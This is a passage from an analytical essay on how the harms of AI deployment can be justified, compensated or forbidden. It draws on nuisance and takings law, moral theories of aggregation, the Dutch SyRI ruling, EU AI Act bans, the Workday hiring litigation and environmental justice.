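Michelman offered a second test, based on fairness, that partly avoids this problem. Refusing to pay is fair if the loser ought to be able to see that people like them would face less risk in the long run if such claims were always refused than if they were always paid. Most people could accept getting nothing for a month of roadworks, because everyone has roadworks nearby at some point and processing the claims would cost more than they are worth. Someone who lives next to a power plant for 30 years could not easily accept that argument, because most people never live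 next to one.

### How much overhead the example can bear

In the worked example, each user could pay $15 to compensate the losers in full and still gain $5. But a compensation system also has *overhead*, the money it spends on lawyers, administration and proof, over and above what it pays to the injured. If overhead is a fraction *h* of the payouts, each user is left with

20 − 15 × (1 + *h*) = 5 − 15*h* dollars

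This reaches zero when *h* is one third, or about 33 cents of overhead for each dollar that the scheme pays out. More generally, the highest overhead that a deployment can bear, as a fraction of payouts, is

total gain ÷ total loss − 1

The result is sensitive to both totals. If each user gained $30, overhead could be as high as the payouts themselves. If there were 600 losers instead of 500, overhead could be at most 11% of the payouts.

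Compensation is easier to afford when losses are concentrated. With 500 losers, the $50 million available for overhead comes to $100,000 per claim, enough for a surveyor, a doctor and many hours of a lawyer's time. If the same $150 million loss were spread over 150,000 people who lost $1,000 each, only about $333 would be available per claim. It would be cheaper to leave many of those people unpaid, and they would also find the loss easier to bear.

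The way the company collects the money can also change the net gain. Suppose half the users gain $10 and the other half $30, so the average is still $20. A $15 charge drives away the first half. If the harm comes from use, as with accidents, it should also fall by half. The remaining users gain $150 million and the losers lose $75 million. The net gain rises from $50 million to $75 million because each user who left had been causing $15 of harm for a $10 benefit.

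If the harm comes from a power plant that runs regardless of how many people use the product, the losses stay at $150 million and the net gain disappears. The company would do better to charge each group according to that group's gain, or to pay the neighbours out of its profits.

### Neighbours who got money but could not stop the plant

The Fifth Amendment restrains governments, so the neighbours of a private plant usually rely on *nuisance* law, which protects people from unreasonable interference with the use of their land. *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), from the New York Court of Appeals, is the best-known decision on whether neighbours can close the plant or only collect money. Seven people sued because dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany had damaged their property. A trial court put their permanent losses at $185,000. The company had invested more than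 $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there.

Under the rule New York courts had followed until then, the neighbours could have had the plant closed. Courts ordered an end to any nuisance that caused substantial damage, however much the order would cost the polluter. In an earlier case, the court had upheld an order against a pulp mill worth over a million dollars because the mill caused damage to one farm that the court later put at $100 a year.

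The Court of Appeals abandoned that rule. It told the trial court to issue an order against the cement plant and then lift it once the company had paid the neighbours for all their past and future losses. The judges decided against giving the company 18 months to find a way to stop the dust, because they doubted that any one company could solve the whole industry's problem so quickly.

If the neighbours had kept the power to close the plant, they could have demanded far more than they had lost, since the investment at stake was about 240 times their losses. The decision took away that bargaining power, but also their right to refuse. The payment was final and bound later buyers of the land.

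Judge Jasen dissented, arguing that the court was "licensing a continuing wrong" and that the company would have no reason to reduce the dust once it had paid. The majority thought that the risk of having to pay would encourage cement makers to look for cleaner methods. Both points are plausible, because a single payment gives a company a reason to be careful before it builds a plant but very little reason afterwards. The lower courts had let the neighbours sue again whenever new damage occurred, which would have kept up the pressure on the company but led to repeated lawsuits.

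Jasen pointed out that the dust also endangered other people's health. The $185,000 covered only the seven who had sued, and the majority left the protection of everyone else to the public health authorities. Comparing $185,000 with $45 million therefore understated the harm.

Jasen would have given the company 18 months to stop the nuisance. But someone who thinks the plant should stay open can still think the neighbours have a right to the money. Keating, in *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong*, describes the principle behind *strict liability*, a duty to pay for harm one causes even without carelessness. Under this principle, a company is responsible for the harm it causes even if it was justified in causing it. Michelman's rule gives the neighbours no such right, because whether they are paid depends on what the payment would cost and what it would prevent.

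### When the people who complain have to pay

In *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972), the Supreme Court of Arizona closed a cattle feedlot and made the developer that had asked for the closure compensate the feedlot's owner. Collins (1973) recounts the case in *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant*. The feedlot had operated since 1956 in a farming area 15 miles west of Phoenix. In 1959 Del Webb bought 20,000 acres nearby for a retirement community, Sun City. The feedlot's new owner expanded it to hold 20,000 to 30,000 cattle, the houses spread towards it, and the smell put off buyers.

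Webb sued, and the court ordered the feedlot to stop operating because it was a nuisance to the people who now lived nearby. But Webb had brought those people to the area, so the court also ordered it to pay a reasonable amount of the feedlot's cost of moving or closing. The Sun City residents had not sued in this case and paid nothing, although they gained most directly. Calabresi and Melamed proposed the same arrangement for pollution disputes that year. This is a liability rule in the polluter's favour, because others can stop the pollution if they compensate the polluter.

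If a developer built houses beside an existing data centre and the buyers couldn't sleep because of it, a court that followed *Spur* could order the data centre to shut down or move, and order the developer to pay the costs. In Southaven, Mississippi, however, the residents were there before xAI built its power plant, so the reason for making Webb pay doesn't apply to them.

### Whether compensation attracts people into harm's way

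Economists often object that people who expect full compensation will take too little care to avoid losses. Suppose a farmer thinks there is an even chance that a utility will take a plot of land for a power line. A barn would cost $100,000 and add $150,000 to the plot's value, but the utility would have to demolish it if the line came. On average the barn would add only $75,000, so it isn't worth building. But if the utility has to pay full value for whatever stands on the plot, the farmer gets $150,000 either way and builds the barn, even though the utility may have to demolish it and charge its customers for the compensation.

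This is a good objection to paying for whatever people choose to put at risk, but a much weaker one to compensation in general. The utility could pay what the plot was worth before anyone knew about the line, so that the farmer would gain nothing by adding a barn. If the utility paid nothing, it would have no financial reason to route the line around existing barns.

Courts hearing nuisance cases face the same question when someone buys land next to an existing nuisance. Collins reports that some courts refuse such buyers any remedy, but most treat the order of arrival as only one factor. If the first arrival always won, someone could open a foul-smelling business in empty country and permanently control how nearby land was used and lower its price.

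The price can still show whether a buyer has already been compensated for the harm. Webb paid about $750 an acre when land on the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000, a difference of $25 million over 20,000 acres. Much of that discount was probably due to the distance from the city, but if part of it was due to the cattle, closing the feedlot without charging Webb would have compensated Webb twice for that part.

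The objection that compensation encourages people to put themselves in harm's way matters less for most harms from AI, because people can't do much to bring those harms on themselves. A family would gain little by trying to be wrongly accused of fraud, and few pedestrians would step in front of a driverless car for the compensation. The objection matters most for land near proposed data centres and power lines, where buyers can read the plans and buy in the hope of compensation.

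### Taking land for power lines

*Eminent domain* is the power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. States give this power to utilities as well as government bodies, and utilities can use it for lines that supply data centres, subject to state law and the public use requirement (Uko 2026, *Government can seize private land*). Owners who refuse to sell still lose their land, and a court can set the price they receive.

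Georgia Power, for example, plans a transmission line that will require more than 300 parcels of land, some with homes on them. According to CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* (2026), the company estimates that 70% to 80% of the power on the line will help serve data centres, and the rest will meet growing demand from homes and other businesses. One family called the process theft. It differs from theft because the law requires the company to pay the owners, but the constitutional standard is market value, which can still leave them worse off.

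The family's complaint also raises the question of who gains. Judge Jasen argued in *Boomer* that nobody may use this power for private gain, and a line that mainly serves a few technology companies looks closer to private gain than a road does. But a utility serves the public, and the Supreme Court has read "public use" broadly. In 2005 it let a Connecticut city take homes for a private development meant to bring jobs, although many states have since passed stricter rules. If the data centres get most of the benefit, the compensation view implies that they should cover most of the cost of the land, rather than leave it to all households that pay for electricity.

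Landowners sometimes win. A Colorado judge ruled that the utility Xcel Energy had no power to condemn a 550-foot strip across a farm and had acted in bad faith. Xcel appealed to the state's Supreme Court, as Jaffe (2026) reported in *A judge told Xcel it couldn't condemn a farmer's land*. The strip was for a power line between two wind farms, not for a data centre, but the ruling shows that a utility can't assume it can condemn land for every project.

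The amount that owners receive is also in dispute. The US Supreme Court has agreed to decide how to set payments when developers of gas infrastructure take land, according to Law360's *Justices Will Resolve Circuit Split Over Pipeline Payouts*. The ruling could affect landowners on the route of any new pipeline that supplies a data centre's gas plant.

### Suing over noise

Someone who lives near a data centre but keeps their land usually gets nothing from eminent domain and has to sue for nuisance, as the neighbours in *Boomer* did. *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026) reports at least six lawsuits over data centre noise in 2026, as of September 1. Microsoft's site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, began operating in June, and residents sued in late July over a low hum. The hum is hard to measure, so it may be difficult to prove that it breaks a numerical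 noise limit. Nuisance law uses the broader test of whether the noise substantially and unreasonably interferes with a normal person's use of their home.

In June, three Mississippi residents sued xAI and SpaceX on behalf of a class that they estimate at more than 10,000 people. They allege negligence and public nuisance, as Scarcella (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI, SpaceX hit with class action over data center 'nuisance'*. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed a similar class action in Tennessee in September for residents of southern Memphis. Michigan residents have sued Hyperscale Data, according to *Residents In Michigan Are Suing A Data Center Over Noise Pollution* (Mogg, 2026).

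TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center are now suing Microsoft* (2026) reports that homeowners near a data-centre campus have sued Microsoft too, after two earlier suits that named only the campus's owner. On the compensation view, it makes sense to seek payment from the companies that profit from the computing as well as from the owner, provided the neighbours can prove that those companies share responsibility for the noise.

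Fearn (2026), in *Data Center Noise Is Keeping Neighbors Up*, found that most people who sue over noise from a data centre that is already running mainly want money and physical changes to the site rather than its closure. This is realistic, because many courts compare the harm of stopping a nuisance with the harm of letting it continue, and a data centre can be worth far more than the value nearby houses have lost. However, physical changes may not be enough. xAI spent more than $20 million on a wall, an earth barrier and trees to muffle its turbines in Southaven, and people more than a mile away still complain about the noise.

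These suits are all recent and appear to be at an early stage, so it isn't yet clear whether the neighbours will get anything. The number of claims could also make the overhead hard to control. Examining 10,000 claims at $5,000 each would cost $50 million, as much as the net gain in the worked example. A court could instead approve a formula based on, for example, each home's distance from the turbines. That would be much cheaper, but it would overpay people who sleep well and underpay some who don't.

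### Why a company's deployment is seldom a taking

If the government had made the noise in Southaven, the residents might have had a constitutional claim. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court found a taking of property when military aircraft flew so low over a chicken farm that the owners had to give up the business. xAI is a private company, so its neighbours would have to bring a nuisance claim or some other ordinary lawsuit. A government permit doesn't usually turn a company's pollution into the government's own act.

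The position may change if a legislature protects data centres from nuisance suits. In 1914 the Supreme Court considered a case in which a fan in a railway tunnel authorised by Congress blew smoke and gas into a nearby house. It held that Congress could not shield the railway from paying for damage so severe and particular to one owner that it amounted to a taking. If a data centre had similar legal protection, its neighbours could try the same argument.

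An AI company can bring a takings claim when a government restricts what it may build. Fearn reports that many states voted in November 2026 to limit or ban new data centres. A developer that had already bought land for one might argue that a ban made the land worthless or upset the expectations behind its investment. The developer would probably struggle to win if the land still had other uses. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so landowners had to argue their cases under the *Penn Central* factors. Even so, the developer could invoke the Fifth Amendment against the state, an option that neighbours whose property loses value because of the data centre usually don't have against the developer.

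Takings law also protects only property. If a government program wrongly accuses a family of fraud, the family may be able to argue that the agency denied it a fair procedure, but the accusation itself is not a taking. The parents of a teenager who died after confiding in a chatbot have no takings claim either, even if the chatbot has helped many other people. They have to sue the company and prove that it was legally responsible for the death.

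## The view that some harms may not be imposed for any total gain

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury won't get any worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the passage and doubts that most people would agree, though he was writing during that year's tournament and was probably joking.

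It is hard to agree with Scanlon and also judge by total harm. If 100 million viewers each miss 15 minutes, they miss 25 million hours of football in total. For the total to favour rescuing Jones, an hour of his agony would have to be at least 25 million times as bad as missing an hour of the match, and even then a large enough audience would reverse the result.

Scanlon answers that a policy is acceptable only if people can justify it to each person it affects, so he compares objections one at a time. Each viewer can object only to losing 15 minutes, since nobody loses the total of 25 million hours. Jones can object to an hour of agony and so has the strongest objection. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, calls such theories individualist because whether an act is permissible depends on what it means for single persons, never for collections of people.

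In the worked example, each user can object only to missing out on $20, while each loser can object to losing $300,000. The losers' objections outweigh the users', and would do so even with ten billion users. Full payment would remove the losers' objections, except where no sum can make up for the loss. This view differs most from the compensation view in those cases.

Comparing people's objections one at a time works badly when the harms are equal. If a rescuer can save either one person or five others, all six have the same objection to being left to die, so the comparison doesn't favour the five. Scanlon replied that one life on each side makes a tie, which the other four lives must break, since otherwise they would make no difference to the decision. Zhang reports that this has not persuaded critics. His reply also doesn't help when there is no tie, as when a rescuer must choose between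 preventing one person's death and preventing a thousand people's paralysis.

### From headaches to a life

Alastair Norcross takes the opposite side in *Comparing harms* (1997), where he considers whether it could be right to kill an innocent person to end a vast number of mild headaches. His main argument proceeds in steps. One death is less bad than some large number of people losing all their limbs, which is less bad than some larger number losing one leg, and so on through broken arms and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each step is right, and if "worse than" carries over from one step to the next as "heavier than" does, then some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

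Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject either a step in the chain or the assumption that the comparisons carry over from one step to the next. Rejecting a step means there is some harm that no number of slightly milder harms could outweigh, which is odd wherever the line falls. Rejecting the assumption is also uncomfortable, because a person might then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and have no way to choose among the three. Some philosophers accept this, arguing that each comparison in the chain involves a little rounding and that the rounding errors add up.

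The chain proves only that some number of headaches would outweigh a death, and that number may be far larger than the number of people alive. With 20 steps, it is about a million if each step requires twice as many people, but 10^20, more than ten billion times the world's population, if each requires ten times as many. So a person could accept the whole argument and still think that no real AI product gives enough small benefits to outweigh a death.

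*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives a shorter argument that doesn't have this gap. Most people think one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that risk would kill five on average. They also think it is reasonable to take a risk that small to avoid a day-long headache, for example by driving to a pharmacy. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) makes a similar point about coal. Everyone knows that some miners will die horribly, but few people think they must therefore give up electricity.

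This is a strong objection to a ban on every activity that will kill someone. It is weaker against the judgment about Jones, because he is already suffering and his rescuers can help him now. Miners are also paid for the risk and can refuse it, at least in principle. Much depends on whether one judges a policy by each person's risk beforehand or by what happens to the worst-off person. Scanlon accepted that a society may build things that will predictably injure somebody, provided the builders take reasonable precautions. On that reading, a chatbot company would be wrong to skip an affordable safeguard for users in crisis, but a rare death despite good safeguards would not by itself make the release wrong.

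### Counting only claims that are close enough

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, looks for a position between Scanlon and Norcross. He starts from two common judgments. A rescuer should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Adding up all the harms contradicts the second judgment, and comparing people one at a time contradicts the first.

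His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, allows some claims to be added up. As Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* describes it, everyone with something at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker ignores irrelevant claims, adds up the rest, giving stronger ones more weight, and chooses the option with the largest sum. In the standard example, given by Mann (2026), who defends this family of views, no number of mild headaches can outweigh a premature death, because a claim to be spared a headache is too weak to be relevant when a life is at stake.

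Voorhoeve's reason for the cut-off is roughly that a claim should count if its holder could justifiably put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. A person may refuse to give up both legs to save a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

When driverless cars injure some people and spare others similar injuries, the principle counts all of those injuries and gives the same result as the net-benefit view. When a fraud-detection program saves each taxpayer $20 but leads to false accusations that ruin several hundred families, the savings do not count. A chatbot can have benefits of both kinds. Its maker could not cite the hours it saves people on letters as a reason to accept a teenager's death, but could cite the users it steered away from suicide, if there were evidence of them.

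Savings that are small for each person can also add up to pay for something large. If the taxpayers' $200 million went to hospitals, it could save 20 people at $10 million a life, and their claims are clearly relevant. A defender of the principle can answer that the government should fund hospitals without ruining anyone. But budgets are limited, so the possibility of using the savings to save lives makes it harder to dismiss a benefit just because it is small for each person.

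The principle also has logical problems. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes a dilemma that Joe Horton posed for all such views. Under some versions, a group that was winning can lose after it gains more and stronger claims than its rival does. The example below uses invented numbers. A claim to avoid a sore wrist has a strength of 10, a lost hand 100, paralysis 900 and death 1,000. A claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side.

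| | Group A | Group B | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 12 lost hands = 1,200 | 200 sore wrists = 2,000 | B |
| After additions to both | 12 lost hands and one paralysis = 2,100 | Two deaths = 2,000 (the 200 wrists no longer count) | A |

Group B was ahead, but adding two lives to B and only one case of paralysis to group A makes B lose, because the paralysis in A makes B's wrist injuries irrelevant. Other versions of the view avoid this result, but under them two groups that each win their own comparison can lose when they are combined and compared with the two losing groups combined. A regulator could then change the answer by approving two AI systems together instead of separately.

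Hart argues that the dilemma is not fatal and that a good theory should require rescuing Jones while still letting numbers count when the harms are close in severity. Van Gils identifies a more practical limit, which is that the versions of the principle that yield Scanlon's verdict on Jones work only when there are no more than two competing groups. A company deciding whether to launch, wait or launch with safeguards may easily face three or more. The principle is therefore more useful for ruling out bad reasons, such as small conveniences offered in exchange for a life, than for ranking every option.

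### Proportionality and the Dutch fraud-detection system

Judges restrict which gains can justify certain harms, though they don't add up relevant claims. In Europe they mostly apply this restriction through a *proportionality test*. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, and a government that interferes with it has to justify the interference step by step. The Hague District Court went through these steps in February 2020, when it ruled on System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud.

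| Step | What judges decide | The SyRI ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Does the measure intrude on private life? | Yes |
| Legal basis | Does a sufficiently clear and public law authorise it? | Left open |
| Aim | Does it serve a purpose that the Convention accepts? | Yes, the country's economic well-being |
| Necessity | Is there a real need, no milder way to meet it, and a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion? | No |

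SyRI let officials pool records on people's work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing, and used a risk model to flag people worth investigating. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands* (2020) reports that seven parties, including a human rights organisation, challenged the law behind it. According to the American Society of International Law, Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, warned the judges of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society". Officials had aimed the system at poor neighbourhoods, so residents there bore the intrusion while the savings went to all taxpayers.

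The government lost because the law failed the fair balance test. It would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, and it did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. Nobody outside the government could check whether the model was biased against people from some backgrounds. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) states that the law did not comply with Article 8. The judges declared the law non-binding (Dommering, 2020, *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*), which ended the system's use.

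An American cost-benefit analyst would have begun by estimating how much fraud SyRI would catch and how many people it would wrongly flag. The Dutch judges didn't need either number. They also didn't need a victim who had lost money, which is useful when the victims are statistical and may never learn why an official picked them. (In a separate scandal at that time, the Dutch tax authority was wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.)

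Proportionality is still much less strict than Scanlon's view. The judges accepted fraud prevention as a good reason to intrude on privacy and left the government free to pass a new law with better safeguards. An important enough public aim can justify a serious intrusion if no milder one would achieve it. In the worked example, a company that left out the $30 million of safeguards would fail at the necessity step even if total gains exceeded total losses.

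### Bans in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes some flat bans. Eight of them took effect in February 2025, as Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, notes. They cover:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone
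- building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- reading emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data
- live face recognition by police in public places

For most of these, a company can't defend itself by showing that the gains exceed the losses.

The ban on live face recognition has exceptions that let police use it to look for abducted or missing people, to prevent an attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. These exceptions fit Voorhoeve's principle well, because saving a life can justify scanning a crowd, but cheaper policing or shorter queues can't, however large the total benefit.

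Two more bans took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The other covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the first ban protects an adult's intimate image with a property rule, and the second is an inalienability rule.

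For AI uses that are risky but legal, the Act relies on procedure. Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. This duty applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify a regulator.

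This duty doesn't apply yet. According to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* (2026), it follows the timetable for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education and credit. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start for those systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until then, a benefits office can introduce a new scoring system without this assessment, although privacy law and the Convention still apply.

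Even when it applies, Article 27 sets no level of harm at which the organisation has to stop. An official could write that a system will probably lead to false accusations against 500 families, describe the complaints procedure, and go ahead. The assessment would mainly help others challenge the decision by giving them a record of what the office knew, which the opponents of SyRI did not have.

### Unequal effects in American hiring

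American employment law protects groups as well as individuals from some harms. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for *disparate impact*, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one race, sex or other protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it.

Applicants must first show the unequal effect. Suppose a screening program passes 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants. The Black applicants' pass rate is two thirds of the white applicants' rate, below the four-fifths that federal agencies have long used as a rough warning sign. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served its needs with a less unequal effect. In age cases, the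 employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

An employer can't meet this test just by showing that the program saves more money than the rejected applicants lose. The saving counts only if the program picks people who can do the job. The search for a less harmful alternative also resembles the necessity step in Europe.

The main AI case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring software of Workday, an American company, and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are reportedly Workday customers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). A biased program that many employers use could concentrate harm by denying the same applicant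 a job at all of them, whereas a biased recruiter denies an applicant only one job.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because its software takes part in deciding whom to reject. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that this theory is secure, despite the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's withdrawal of its guidance on AI in hiring, because it rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent". In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over nationwide to join the age claim.

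Workday has lost most of the disputes since then. In March 2026 the judge held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, HR Dive (2026) reported. In June she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software there, though she dismissed one plaintiff's race claim, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In early July she refused to let the company appeal the age decision immediately, which is the latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

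No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse a wider class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It also argues that applicants describe the same rejections or silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched the features on as from 112 that had. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

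The comparison between employers is weaker evidence than it looks, because most applications fail everywhere. The plaintiffs cite 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, a biased program and a fair one would both produce long lists of rejections. Pass rates for older and younger applicants, with the features on and off, would be more useful. But Workday argues that the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include age, and Law360 reports that another ruling let the company withhold its bias tests under attorney-client privilege.

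In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and tells agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the order's argument that the doctrine pushes employers into racial balancing to avoid lawsuits. This argument appeals to rights, since it assumes that each applicant is entitled to individual treatment whatever the group totals. Supporters of the doctrine can reply that applicants aren't getting individual treatment either when a program marks them down for traits that correlate with race or age. Intent is also a poor test for software, because a program trained on past hiring can repeat old patterns without anyone wanting it to.

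The order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they can expect much less help from federal agencies. In December 2025 the Justice Department also rescinded its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, a change that also matters for pollution permits. New York and New Jersey, however, have written disparate-impact protections into state law.

### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

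In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Face-recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security camera to an old driving licence photo of him. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photos. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Williams sued.

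Face recognition can help police solve crimes, which benefits everyone in a city a little, but an innocent person it matches can lose their freedom and perhaps their job. The photo line-up was a poor safeguard because the software selects people who resemble the suspect. A witness who sees one of them among five strangers will tend to repeat the software's mistake by choosing the lookalike.

Detroit settled in June 2024, paying Williams $300,000 and agreeing to change how its police use the software. They may no longer arrest someone based on a face-recognition match, even one followed directly by a photo line-up, unless independent evidence links the person to the crime. Officers must be trained on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and the department had to review its cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

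If Detroit had only paid compensation, the police could have treated $300,000 as the price of an occasional wrongful arrest, much as the cement company in *Boomer* could keep making dust once it had paid its neighbours. The new rules may prevent some correct arrests where a match is the only evidence. On the rights view, that is acceptable because the police have no right to jail a person on evidence this weak, even if doing so would solve more crimes. The terms bind only Detroit, and the court can enforce them for four years.

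## The view that those at risk must have a say: environmental justice and the Southaven turbines

Robert Williams gained some influence over how Detroit's police use face recognition only after they had jailed him. On the participation view, people who face a serious risk should have a say before anyone imposes it on them. A deployment that doesn't give them that say is unfair even if its total gains exceed total losses and the company pays for the damage.

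### Why it matters who decides

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes a rural Massachusetts town that fought a planned hazardous waste plant. Residents objected both to the risk and to a state law that gave the town no power to refuse the plant. Young argues that theories of justice concerned only with who ends up with what miss objections of the second kind.

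Asking residents also has practical benefits, because they often know things that an agency doesn't, and officials who won't breathe the smoke have less reason to look for a cleaner design. But on the participation view, having a say matters even when it doesn't change the outcome, because accepting a risk is different from having it forced on you.

Defenders of this view also give weight to the burdens a community already carries. Losses from different decisions won't even out over time, as people who go by the total expect, if the same neighbourhood gets the highway, the landfill and then the power plant. Earlier burdens can also make a new one more harmful. Health studies usually find that a given rise in fine particles increases the death rate by a given percentage. If a new plant raises the rate by 1%, it causes 0.8 extra deaths a year among 10,000 people whose death rate is 8 per 1,000,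 but 1.2 where poor health has already pushed the rate to 12. A cost-benefit analyst could count that difference, but not the unfairness of burdening the same people every time.

It is less clear how much say is enough. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, sorted public involvement into eight rungs, from manipulation up to citizen control. She put consultation in the middle because officials can hold a hearing and then do what they had already planned. A local veto gives the neighbours the protection of what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule, but they hold the veto as a group, so a town of 50,000 can vote for a plant that harms 500 people on its edge, none of whom agreed to it. If each of the 500 had a veto instead, the holdout problem would return.

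### When a small group loses and when it can block

Ordinary politics already gives people some say, and the economist Mancur Olson gave reasons to expect small groups to do well in it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he pointed out that everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. A member will pay for the whole campaign alone only if

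*F* × *V* > *C*

Here *V* is what winning is worth to the group, *F* is that member's share of it, and *C* is the cost of the campaign. In the worked example, stopping the deployment is worth $150 million to the 500 losers, or $300,000 each. If a successful campaign costs $200,000, any one of them would do better to fund it alone than to lose. Keeping the system is worth $200 million to the users, but each has only $20 at stake, so hardly any of them will write a letter.

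The 500 often lose, though by that reasoning they should usually win. This is partly because their real opponent is the company, not its users. If the company earns $5 from each user, it has $50 million at stake and can't leave the campaigning to others. Olson's condition can also be met when nobody in the group has the money for a campaign, even though the campaign would be worth it. And statistical victims don't know that they have anything to lose, so nobody can organize the families whom a fraud-detection program will wrongly flag next year.

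In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or spread widely.

| | Benefits spread widely | Benefits concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread widely** | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| **Costs concentrated** | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest-group politics |

If we count only its users and losers, the worked example is a case of entrepreneurial politics. The losers fight hard, and the policy usually passes only if a campaigner or an ambitious politician takes up the cause of the many who gain a little. In Wilson's typical cases, the losers were companies facing safety and pollution rules. When a company is the main winner, as with many data centres, the dispute looks more like interest-group politics, with a firm opposing its neighbours. If the smoke spreads over a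 million people and slightly raises each person's risk, the dispute becomes client politics, and the company may meet little resistance.

So a small group has a good chance of blocking a project if its members know they are at risk, have some money, and can take the matter to local officials who need their votes. It will probably lose if its members are poor or unaware of the risk, or if a distant agency decides.

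### Warren County and the studies that followed

Historians usually trace the start of the American environmental justice movement to the 1982 protests in Warren County, North Carolina, a poor and mostly Black county. Four years earlier, truckers had secretly dumped oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, along about 240 miles of the state's roads, and the state decided to bury the contaminated soil in the county. Residents sued and lost. When the trucks came, protesters lay down in front of them, and police made more than 500 arrests in about six weeks. The state filled the landfill anyway. It later spent about $18 million detoxifying the soil, finishing about 20 years after the protests.

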